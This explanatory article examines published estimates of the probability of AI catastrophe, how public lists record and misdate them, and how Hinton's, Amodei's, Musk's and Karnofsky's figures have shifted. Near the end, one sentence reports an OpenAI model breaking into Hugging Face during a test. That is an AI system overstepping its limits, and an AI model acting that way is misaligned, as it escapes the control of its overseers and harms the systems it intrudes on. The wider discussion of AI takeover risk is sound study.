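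In an online discussion of the draft, Carlsmith predicted that people who disagreed with his total would mostly disagree about the premises, whatever they thought of the method. The reviews largely support him. Soares reached 77% by multiplying three probabilities, and Lifland reached 30% by multiplying six. Kokotajlo's answers are the best evidence for the objection to the method. His six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, which makes the odds 2.4 times as high. But the odds at 44% are about 14 times those at Carlsmith's 5%, so the premises account for much more of the difference than the method does. Kokotajlo also argued for giving some weight to the views of pessimists, which may explain part of the rise from 44% to 65%.

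The superforecasters' answers show a similar gap. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall. The gap doesn't prove much, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the totals.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected more generally in the same online discussion. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that none will happen by then. If one is in fact coming, he argued, careful study should not leave anyone so confident of the opposite. Carlsmith answered with an imaginary forecaster, Bob, who has been wrong 99 times out of 100. It is reasonable to doubt Bob's next prediction, he said, even if it turns out to be right. Another commenter thought the two sides of the question weren't symmetrical, since most events described in that much detail never happen.

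### Lower bounds as anchors

Bensinger also thought that people worried about AI tended to publish the low end of what they believed. One of his examples was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Karnofsky had given a chance of "at least 10%" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years, or at least 1% if he wanted to be very sure of the claim. A minimum is easier to defend and may be enough to justify working on the problem. But Bensinger complained that readers don't learn the writer's actual estimate and anchor on the lowest number in the range. He saw the same danger in giving a low figure for catastrophe to avoid sounding alarmist.

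Carlsmith agreed that caution was a reason to pay attention to the higher estimates, and said he might give them more prominence in the report. But he thought that deciding what to prepare for was different from stating a best guess, and that exaggerating for safety's sake had its own risks. He said he had tried to avoid erring in either direction. His 2022 revision, "more than 10%", nevertheless took the form Bensinger had objected to, a minimum that could mean 11% or 40%.

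## Public lists of estimates and how far they can be relied on

Public lists are the usual starting point for checking whether a researcher has changed their estimate, but the answer can depend on the list. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* includes both Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% and his 2022 revision to more than 10%, while Wikipedia's table has no row for him. The lists have different rules about who may add an entry, what counts as a source, and whether an old figure stays when a new one is added.

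### Aird's database and the AI Impacts page

The oldest of the main lists is a spreadsheet by Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) announced it on 15 April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suspected that most of his readers had seen estimates from only one source, an informal survey of researchers at a 2008 conference, whose median answer put the probability of extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 at 5%. He also suspected that the survey had influenced decisions as large as his own choice of career. He expected a similar influence from a new book, *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. Aird therefore collected every estimate he could find, hoping that their anchoring effects would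 partly cancel out. He put a blank copy of the spreadsheet at the top of the post so that people could write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's.

Anyone may suggest an entry, but Aird still reviews and curates the list, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He accepted interviews and forum comments as sources, as well as academic papers. In a copy from May 2020, Aird gave the estimator, the year, a description of the event, the figure, the source, and whether he had properly read the source. He put most conditional estimates on a separate sheet.

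Revisions went into a notes column. In the main columns, Rohin Shah's row gives about 5% for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by working against humans. Aird explains only in the note that this was Shah's opinion before he took other people's views into account, and that Shah seemed to have moved to about 9% in 2020.

Aird last updated the database on 1 May 2023, so it misses almost everything people have said since reporters began asking for figures.

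The AI Impacts page draws heavily on Aird's spreadsheet. Jeffrey Heninger wrote most of the page, which AI Impacts calls an early draft that may contain errors. The version of 1 December 2023 has 25 rows for 15 people, because new estimates are added without removing old ones. A column headed "Most Recent?" marks whether each estimate is the person's latest, with "No" beside Carlsmith's 5% and "Yes" beside his later figure.

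The same column is also confusing because it separates best guesses from conditional estimates. In one conversation in 2019, the safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. Only the middle estimate has a "Yes", although all three are equally recent.

Some of the labels are wrong. The page marks Christiano's 2019 guess, that failures of alignment reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, as his most recent estimate, although he had published his detailed breakdown seven months before the page's last edit. It also marks Shah's 5% as his latest and omits the 9% from Aird's note.

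Details were also lost in copying. Aird lists the researcher Stuart Armstrong's estimate of the chance that humanity does not survive AI as "50, 40, or 33%". According to Aird's note, Armstrong first gave a two-thirds chance of survival, then changed it to 50% for a truly superintelligent AI and 60% for AI in general. AI Impacts prints this as 0.33–0.5, which looks like one uncertain estimate, although the 40% and the 50% answer different questions.

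The page's best feature is the column that gives the event each estimate is for. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has 7% in 2022 for AI destroying the world and 19% in 2023 for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control most intellectual work. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, has 50% in 2020 for an existential catastrophe and 25% in 2023 for an AI coup. Neither pair shows how an estimate of the same event changed, though someone who read only the numbers would conclude that hers had nearly tripled and his had halved.

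Outsiders also can't check every source. The page's sources for the forecaster Peter Wildeford's 22% are a Slack channel and a private conversation. The page also includes an undated breakdown of his that adds up to about 25%, with a note that he has since changed his estimate.

### PauseAI's list

PauseAI, which publishes the *List of p(doom) values*, campaigns for a pause in AI development and ends the page with an appeal to join. It chooses the entries, links each percentage to a source and ranks them from highest to lowest. It places other dangers among them, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack. The estimate from Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, comes directly after one round of Russian roulette. These comparisons make a percentage easier to imagine, but they put risks known from counting deaths next to personal judgments.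 Some of the comparisons also cover a stated period, such as a year, while most of the people's estimates don't. PauseAI warns that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing.

The list gives the years of two surveys but no date for any person's estimate, so readers can only guess how old an estimate is from details such as job titles. The May 2026 version still describes Khan as head of the commission and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as working at Meta, though both had left.

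In an earlier version of its list, PauseAI explained that Geoffrey Hinton's figure was the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. The later note omits the event, time span and condition, and gives only his recent description of good outcomes as "Kinda 50-50" and his earlier mention of 10%. PauseAI also removed a note that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was specifically for AI takeover.

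Christiano also moved up the ranking. In the earlier version he was between Khan and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with a note that the cumulative risk goes to 50% once AI reaches human level. By May 2026 he was between the safety researcher Jan Leike and a survey of AI engineers, and the note was gone. PauseAI had probably replaced the lower of the two numbers he gave in spring 2023 with the higher. Anyone comparing the two versions would think he had become much more worried, although both numbers came from the same interview.

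### Wikipedia's table

Anyone can edit Wikipedia's table, which had 39 rows on 29 November 2026. Its sources include news articles, podcasts, videos and people's own posts on X. Each person has one row with a figure, a short description and, in all but nine rows, a date. Only four rows have a note giving a time span. Some notes are careful. For example, according to the note on Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, his 50% was conditional on someone creating superintelligence. According to another note, Holden Karnofsky's "10–90%" was a comment on other people's overconfidence, which casts doubt on listing it as his own estimate.

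When a person gives a new figure, Wikipedia's editors usually replace the old one. For example, the row for the live streamer Destiny gives 5% and cites an episode titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", but doesn't include his earlier figure. The row for Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, is an exception because it includes a note that his estimate had risen from about 20% two years before. Wikipedia stores every earlier version of its pages, so readers could recover some of this history, but few do.

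Christiano's row is out of date in a different way. It gives 50%, dated 3 May 2023, and leaves out his September 2026 estimates of 4% and 15%. The reference to his 2023 breakdown has an access date of 7 October 2026, so an editor had looked at one of his sources after he gave those estimates. The note based on that breakdown also gives about 20% for human extinction, but his figure was for the death of most humans.

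Lists also draw on one another. One source for Roman Yampolskiy's row is a post in which the computer scientist, who is almost certain of doom, gave his figure and linked to PauseAI's list. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a later chart, refers readers to both PauseAI and Wikipedia. An error in one list can therefore appear in several others and seem independently confirmed.

### The chart by Leiss and Smith

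Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. The compilers chose the entries from interviews, surveys, social media posts and other public statements. They sorted people into four groups by their reasoning about whether outside control of AI is enough. The most hopeful group believes outside control is enough, the second believes the problem is solvable with effort, the third believes outside control is inadequate, and the last believes alignment is unsolvable.

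This grouping can separate people who give the same percentage for different reasons, which no other list attempts to do. But it depends on how the compilers interpret each person's reasons, and people have often given a number without explaining it. The last group's label, "near-certain", describes a probability rather than a reason, so the grouping still partly depends on the numbers.

The chart also marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI systems as having a conflict of interest. That definition would exclude employees such as Carlsmith and Hubinger. The chart shows a range where a person gave one, but it has no time axis, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate has changed. The compilers advise caution in comparing the entries directly.

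### Shane Legg's answer of 2011

Wikipedia lists an estimate of about 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and dates it to 23 May 2025, but he gave it in 2011. That year Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, asked a number of experts about AI risk, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. He asked Legg for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. Legg answered that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

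Legg's range of 5% to 50% spans a 19-fold difference in odds, so it mostly shows how little he thought anyone knew. The rest of his reply is more informative. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

The 2025 date is the day a Wikipedia editor opened the post. It makes the figure look like the opinion of a senior industry scientist two years after the release of GPT-4. It is unclear whether Legg still holds that opinion. After Google bought DeepMind, a LessWrong user asked him for a follow-up to find out whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that they were not doing any media at the time.

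Wikipedia's editors made the same mistake in at least two other rows, where it had little effect. In Toby Ord's row they used the date of a news article, although his 10% matches the estimate in his 2020 book.

| Person | Figure | Date in Wikipedia's table | Date of the source or statement | What the table's date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 5–50% | 23 May 2025 | 2011 | An editor's visit to the page |
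| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | 19 June 2024 | 11 March 2024 | An editor's visit to the page |
| Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | 0–10% | 22 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | An editor's visit to the page |
| Toby Ord | 10% | 8 October 2023 | 2020 | A news article |

The errors all give estimates later dates than they should have. A plot of the table's estimates over time would place Legg's and Ord's after the release of GPT-4, although both men made them before it.

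### Fridman's 10% and Kokotajlo's 70%

Wikipedia's row for the podcast host Lex Fridman correctly gives 10%, although the source it cites is an interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Fridman defines p(doom) as the probability that advanced AI destroys all of human civilization, says his own is about 10%, and asks Pichai for his. Pichai doesn't give a number. He calls the underlying risk "pretty high" but is optimistic because he expects humanity to unite against the danger if it becomes serious.

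A post on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless reports that Pichai estimates about 10%. Its writer had built a tool that searches 392 podcast episodes by meaning, and was summarizing the results of a search for p(doom). The number is in the host's question, and the episode's title includes Pichai's name, so the most likely explanation is that the tool or its user attributed the host's words to Pichai.

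The same post puts both Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at around 20%. It calls this the lowest on the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Wikipedia gives 70–80% for Kokotajlo, citing an interview that he and Alexander gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. In the transcript, Kokotajlo says that his p(doom) is "infamously high, like 70%", so Wikipedia is right or close to it. The odds at 70% are more than nine times the odds at 20%, so the post's error is larger than most of the real changes of mind on record.

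The 20% probably came from Alexander. The only support for it in the post is a quotation in which he says he isn't convinced that alignment won't happen by default. Another passage may have added to the confusion, because Alexander gave about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario describes and then said "It's Daniel's estimate". He meant that the scenario's timetable was Kokotajlo's, but a search tool or a hurried reader could easily attribute the 20% to Kokotajlo.

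### Who gets into a list

In 2020 Aird worried that most people who make such estimates are especially concerned about existential risk, and so are "selected for" above-average pessimism. He also thought their estimates were unlikely to be very independent, since many of these people had probably seen one another's figures. The forum post drew a similar objection. After its author presented a range of 10–99%, a commenter replied that podcasts about AI safety attract people with higher estimates than those who never appear on them. The author agreed and acknowledged that people who reject the whole question, such as LeCun, don't typically go on those shows.

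Wikipedia's table favours well-known people instead, and includes a live streamer and two technology journalists. It lists only five of the 15 people on the AI Impacts page: Ord, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Andrew Critch and Scott Aaronson. Carlsmith and Shah are missing, although they defined their events more precisely than most. David Dalrymple, who until recently led a British government programme on AI safety, is also missing, although The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* announced in July 2026 that he had lowered his estimate to 5%.

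The lists also include only people who have given a number. Pichai called the risk "pretty high" and has no row. In his Toronto lectures in November 2026, Christiano warned of the overall risk but gave no percentage for it, so a list of percentages can't record that warning. Any average of the rows leaves out people who think about the danger but decline to quantify it, and nobody knows whether they are on the whole more or less worried than the people listed.

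Where the remaining rows lack dates, a reader can't tell whether a range such as 10–30% describes one person's uncertainty on one day or spans separate figures from different years. Even correctly dated estimates come from different times. Karnofsky's estimate dates from August 2022 and Aaronson's from October 2026, and GPT-4 and several generations of more capable models came out in between.

Combining two lists can reveal a change that is missing from one of them. AI Impacts lists 2% for Aaronson in 2023, and Wikipedia lists 5–50% in 2026. The 2% was his estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, while he said the 5–50% depends on the definition of doom. A reader who saw only the percentages would see a rise of uncertain size, but much of the difference may come from the question.

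### What a good record would hold

A good record would keep every statement, each in its own row. A single percentage leaves out much of this information, as Legg's answer shows.

| Field | Wikipedia's row | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 5–50% | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Event | None | Human extinction |
| Time span | None | Within a year of something like human-level AI |
| Condition | None | AI is "badly done", in the interviewer's words |
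| Deference to others | None | Not stated |
| Confidence | None | Thought nobody had a good estimate |
| Date of the statement | 23 May 2025 | 2011 |
| Date of the last check | 23 May 2025 (in the reference) | 23 May 2025 |

An entry taken from a recording should also name the speaker and the minute, which would have prevented the errors about Pichai and Kokotajlo. If the compiler converted words or odds into a percentage, the entry should include the original wording, as Aird did for figures such as Ord's "1 in 6" for total existential risk. The list should also include people who declined to give a number when asked, with their answers in words.

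CSER researchers also warn users of these databases against repeating the estimates as facts or combining them without checking how they interact. They urge particular caution in public, because other people can easily sensationalize the figures, even when the original coverage is responsible.

A record this detailed takes a lot of work, because someone has to read every source and return to the record when a person speaks again. Aird's spreadsheet comes closest, but it stopped in 2023. Wikipedia's table has rows from October 2026 but few of these details. Aird offers, on his spreadsheet's front sheet, to review an improved copy if someone else makes one, and to replace his own with a link to it.

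## Hinton, Amodei and Musk: repeated figures about different events

Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each repeated a figure between 10% and 25% so often that reporters quote it as a settled opinion. In the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios listed a 10–20% chance of extinction from Hinton, a risk "as high as 20%" from Musk and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Amodei. Axios presented all three as long-standing agreement with Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. But Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, and Axios gave no deadline for any of the three estimates.

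Hinton has the longest series of statements, and accounts of it conflict. According to one, he became much less worried between 2023 and the end of 2024, while according to another he became more worried.

### Hinton's statements from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Hinton's figure or words | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Between "naught percent and 100 percent" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
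| May 2023 | "you should say 50 per cent" | AI kills humanity | None |
| New Year 2024 | 50% | AI seizes control, if it surpasses humans | None |
| Undated | "10 per cent chance these things will wipe out humanity" | Extinction | 20 years |
| June 2024 | "50-50 chance it will get more intelligent than us" | AI surpasses humans | 20 years |
| June 2024 | "more than 50%" in his own opinion; "sort of 10 to 20%" allowing for other people's | Existential threat | None |
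| December 2024 | 10–20% | Destruction of humanity, in press reports | 30 years, in press reports |
| April 2025 | "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" | AI takeover | None |
| May or June 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| 9 September 2026 | "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years, from the question |
| September 2026 | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None |

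In spring 2023 Hinton tried not to give a number. When a CBS interviewer asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was between 0% and 100% and "not inconceivable". His 50% figure dates from May, the month he left Google. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that he again declined to give a figure. When pressed, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50%.

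Giving each alternative an equal probability is a rule for people who know almost nothing, and its answer depends on how they count the alternatives. If the alternatives are that AI kills humanity or doesn't, each gets a half. If they are that AI kills everyone, that it rules over the survivors, or that humans stay in charge, killing everyone gets a third. Hinton told Lazarus that he saw a "significant chance" of humanity being wiped out, so he was worried, but the 50% doesn't measure how worried he was.

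Hinton's next 50% figure was conditional. In The Asia Business Daily's *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control*, an interview for New Year 2024, he gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, and a 50% chance that an AI which had done so would seize control. Together these imply a 25% chance that AI surpasses people in that period and then takes over, which need not mean killing everyone. The headline kept the condition, but a reader who remembered only the number would double the implied chance of a takeover.

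Hinton's clearest figure for extinction comes from a press column, which is undated in the copy on Today in the Markets. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, which he thought would be "a reasonable number". He had described two dangers to the columnist: people using AI for things like bioterrorism, and AI systems evolving a drive for control. He gave the 10% figure after his remarks on control, so it probably leaves out deliberate misuse.

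In June 2024 Hinton gave three different probabilities. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), the 50% is the chance that AI becomes more intelligent than people within 20 years, and it doesn't cover what happens after that. At a session with METR, he said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He added that he didn't usually say so, because other people thought it was lower, and that 10–20% was a plausible figure after taking into account the views of everyone he knew.

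The figure above 50% is therefore his independent impression, and the 10–20% is his all-things-considered view. Deferring to the people he knows cuts his odds to a quarter or less of what they would otherwise be, a bigger difference than most changes of mind on record. Hinton also gave his own opinion at a lecture in Toronto, where he said his best guess was that AI systems would take over and that he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

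Hinton gave AI a 50% chance of becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years. If AI has to do that before it can threaten their existence, his figure above 50% for catastrophe can't be a forecast for the same period. He must have meant a longer time span, or the risk once such AI exists.

### A fall from 50% or a rise from 10%

In December 2024 Hinton gave a 10–20% probability of AI catastrophe on BBC Radio 4. Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reported that he had "upped" his earlier prediction of 10% because the technology was developing "much faster" than he had expected. JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?*, an unsigned survey of such estimates, cites the same interview as evidence that his estimate had fallen. It says he started at roughly 50% for AI "taking over" in 2023 and came down to 10–20%, and suggests he thought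 people were responding to the warnings.

The two accounts start from different earlier statements. The newsletter's 50% could be Hinton's remark about Pascal, which was about ignorance, or his New Year figure, which assumed that AI had already surpassed people. Macao News' 10% matches the figure he would have given governments. Neither account mentions his June 2024 answer, in which he put his independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered view at 10–20%. His independent impression had not fallen by then, and the press reported the same 10–20% as a rise six months later.

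The newsletter's explanation is also weak because it mentions faster progress than expected, which is normally a reason to think the danger is greater. The newsletter and Macao News also describe different events. The newsletter quotes Hinton on the chance of AI "taking over", while Macao News writes of AI destroying humanity.

The apparent rise from 10% may come entirely from the longer time span. The 10% in the undated column covered 20 years, while the press applied the December figure to 30 years, so the later figure should be higher even if Hinton thought the risk per year had not changed.

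### Converting between time spans

The simplest way to compare probabilities over different periods is to assume a constant yearly risk. Every year carries the same chance of catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving thirty years is then the chance of surviving ten years, multiplied by itself three times. To go from thirty years to ten, one takes the cube root of the chance of survival:

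P(catastrophe in 10 years) = 1 − (1 − P(catastrophe in 30 years))^(1/3)

If the thirty-year risk is 10%, the chance of survival is 0.9. The cube root of 0.9 is about 0.965, so the ten-year risk is about 3.5%. If the thirty-year risk is 20%, the ten-year risk is about 7.2%. For other periods, the new chance of survival is the old one raised to the power of the new number of years divided by the old number.

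| Original figure | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years | 5.1% | 10% | 14.6% |
| 10% over 30 years | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 20% over 30 years | 7.2% | 13.8% | 20% |
| 10% over 10 years | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |

At a constant annual risk, Hinton's 10% over 20 years is equivalent to 14.6% over 30, close to the middle of the 10–20% range he gave in December 2024. If he gave the 10% figure before then, his estimate may not have changed.

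The 10% that he accepted on television in September 2026 was for ten years, which makes it higher than his usual 10–20% over thirty years, equivalent to about 3.5–7% over ten. Going from 3.5–7% to 10% multiplies the odds by between 1.4 and 3.1. Over thirty years, a 10% risk per decade adds up to 27%, well above his usual range.

### The Newsnight interview and the shorter time span

On 9 September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about Hubinger's claim of a "greater than 10% chance" that AI could kill all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Hinton answered that nobody knew how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and he said yes when Derbyshire repeated this back to him. NDTV adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to put the risk at only 1%.

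Both the number and the decade came from the question. Hinton agreed that 10% was not unreasonable, but someone whose own figure was 5% or 20% could have said the same. NDTV's opening sentence describes him as endorsing the prediction of "more than a 10% chance", although he agreed only to 10%. His answer is good evidence that he no longer considers extinction within ten years a remote possibility, but it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

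He also said in that interview that his time span had shortened. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, reports that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. The summary presents these as periods in which the catastrophe could happen, but they closely resemble his earlier estimates of when AI would overtake people. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Two months later he told Lazarus that AI might become smarter than people in 20 years, or in five.

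Earlier arrival of such AI raises the ten-year risk under either reading, but it also makes a constant yearly risk a poor model of what Hinton believes. If the danger comes mainly from AI that is smarter than people, the risk is low until that AI exists. Suppose someone gives extinction a 15% chance over thirty years and expects AI to overtake people in about twenty. They might put the chance of extinction in the first decade at only 2%. If they then come to expect AI to overtake people within ten years, they might raise that ten-year estimate to 10% and leave the thirty-year estimate at 15%.

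Hinton's other statements in 2026 fit this pattern. PureSource News, a minor news site, reported that at a summit in New York in late May or early June he gave a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. If the report is accurate, this and the December 2024 figure are his two most comparable estimates, and they are the same. Their 30-year windows end about a year and a half apart, which makes little difference. In September, soon after Newsnight, he again gave 10–20%, this time for catastrophic harm and without a deadline, in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

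So his estimate for the next ten years has probably risen, but there is no good evidence that his estimate for the next thirty has. The rise may be larger than calculated above, because someone who expected superhuman AI to be decades away would have assigned the first decade a probability below 3.5–7%.

In autumn 2026, Hinton told The Guardian that he expects humanity to find out within the next decade, or even sooner, whether it can manage the risks of AI, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report on the interview, *Poate că ne-ar fi fost mai bine fără IA*. He thinks success could bring a "wonderful future" and does not consider himself a doomer. He also expects a serious accident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems.

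### A guess that Hinton uses as a warning

Hinton describes his numbers as rough guesses. In April 2025 he told CBS that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and he called his 10–20% a "wild guess", as Fortune reported. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are only giving their gut feeling. He said much the same to NDTV in September 2026.

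Hinton uses the number to argue for caution. He would tell governments the risk is 10% over 20 years, and in June 2024 he wanted companies to spend 20–30% of their computing power on studying how AI might escape human control. That advice would be much the same if the risk were 5% or 30%. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) covers Huang's complaint that the figure isn't scientific and reports Hinton's position that even a fairly small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because nobody could reverse it.

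Hinton means his 10–20% as a warning, and it is already high enough to serve as one, so he could keep repeating it even if he had grown more worried. That purpose also gives him a reason to state a figure that other people will find credible. He told METR in June 2024 that he kept quiet about his own higher estimate because others disagreed with it. His unchanged 10–20% is therefore weak evidence about whether his independent impression has changed. The METR session is the only statement in the series that gives both of his views, so there is no later pair to compare it with.

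### Amodei: 10–25% and 25%

In 2023 Amodei told the podcast host Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be between 10% and 25%. His estimate included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflict that AI might cause between them. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

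It is hard to say whether this was a rise. His odds had tripled by 2025 if his best guess in 2023 was near the bottom of the range, but had not moved if it was near the top. The later phrase is also vaguer. A devastating war or a lasting dictatorship would surely count as things going really, really badly, but it isn't clear how much lesser damage would. Neither figure has a deadline, so the two aren't directly comparable, although they are close enough to rule out a large fall.

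JLW Newsletter concludes that Amodei's estimate "hasn't changed much over time". That may be right, but the newsletter's evidence is unreliable. Its quotation from the Bartlett interview ends with "really, really badly", the phrase Amodei used with Axios two years later. The newsletter probably merged the two statements, which would make his wording look more consistent than it was.

The missing deadline also limits what readers can infer from an unchanged estimate. Someone who is sure that companies will eventually build powerful AI, and who puts the chance of disaster at 25% whenever they do, has no reason to revise that figure when the technology arrives sooner than expected. Their estimate for the next five years, however, would rise sharply. When Amodei backed calls to slow frontier development in September 2026, his estimate without a deadline could still have been 25%.

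Press coverage that month still used his older figures. Axios cited his 25% from 2025, with its date, in its article on the extinction debate. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the same week, it gave an undated 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome". A list that dated each figure by its article would show two Amodei estimates for September 2026, though he had made neither that month.

### Musk: 10–20%, 20% and the agreement with Hinton

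Published figures for Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, run from roughly 10% to 30%. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit in California, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Both statements are about the same event and neither has a deadline, so they are nearly comparable. The later figure is at the top of the earlier range, so his estimate had at most about doubled.

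Axios' two articles from September 2026 give Musk's estimate of the risk as "as high as 20%" and "around 20%". In the first, 20% is his highest figure, and in the second it is his typical one. This difference is small compared with the imprecision of his own "10% or 20%".

Musk's figure also isn't independent of Hinton's. At the 2024 summit Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton about the 10% or 20%. A year later Hinton told CBS that he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10–20%. By then Hinton had told METR that his 10–20% took account of the opinions of everyone he knew.

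## Ranges, lower bounds and "more than zero"

Hinton and Musk's range of 10–20% is narrow compared with the answers of several other prominent people. Holden Karnofsky and the safety researcher Jan Leike have both given 10–90%, and Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear has given 5–50%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the probability is above zero, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic only that it is above 10%. People who give such answers can change their minds a great deal without having to correct themselves. The table shows the largest rise in odds that each answer allows.

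| Answer | Given by | Largest rise in odds it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Hinton and Musk, repeatedly | 2.25 times |
| 5–50% | Shear, undated | 19 times |
| 10–90% | Karnofsky, 2022; Leike, 2023 | 81 times |
| More than 10% | Hubinger, 2026 | No limit |
| More than 0% | Hassabis, 2024; Altman, 2025 | No limit |

Christiano's estimated odds of the near-term danger rose roughly fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Every row except the top one gives a range wide enough to contain a change of that size.

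"More than zero" can't be revised downwards either. Under Bayes' rule, a probability that starts above zero stays above zero however reassuring the evidence is, so Altman and Hassabis would have to withdraw the answer only if catastrophe were proved impossible.

### Karnofsky's 10–90%

Karnofsky's range began as a remark about other people's opinions. In August 2022 he was discussing a "nearcast", his term for a prediction that assumes transformative AI arrives very soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen" in that case, meaning anyone below 10% or above 90%. He could have written this whether his own estimate was 15% or 80%.

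A list that prints "10–90%" beside his name also omits the condition. If someone gave such AI a 20% chance of coming very soon, a takeover risk of 10–90% in that case would add only 2–18 percentage points to their overall estimate. Karnofsky dropped the condition when he reused the sentence in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later essay on his blog Cold Takes, replacing the words "in this nearcast" with an ellipsis. He called the sentence the best he could do, because he didn't think anyone had much sense yet of how the hopes and the difficulties balanced out.

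He was more definite in a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10, but thought we would "probably get a happy ending" even if we did a horrible job. The podcast's summary gives this as roughly 50/50 odds. "Probably" implies a chance of a bad ending somewhat below a half. The bad endings he worries about also include a person using AI to seize power, so his probability of AI takeover should be lower still.

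Part of his reasoning was that AI systems of roughly human ability might, like most people, have plenty of bad motives without trying to take over. Large numbers of them could then produce far more alignment research in a few months than humans ever have. He also expected that if most of the world's AI was well behaved, it would usually defeat the rest.

He had changed his mind. Around the start of 2025 he had circulated a private document called "Less Dignity, More Hope", about how society's response to AI had disappointed him while the technology had turned out better than he feared. A table that still listed 10–90% would not show this change.

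Karnofsky's newer view calls for some caution because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic. He had joined the company that year, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. He also relied on the observation that researchers were looking for AI systems that seek power and resources and mostly weren't finding them, which he made a year before an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

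### Leike and Shear

Leike gave his 10–90% range in July 2023, when he was helping to lead a new OpenAI team working on aligning superintelligence. Lists of such estimates quote it without specifying an event, time span or condition. His interview with 80,000 Hours the following month may explain why the range was so wide. He didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and didn't think anyone else did. His plan was to align only the next generation of models, use those to help align the generation after, and repeat.

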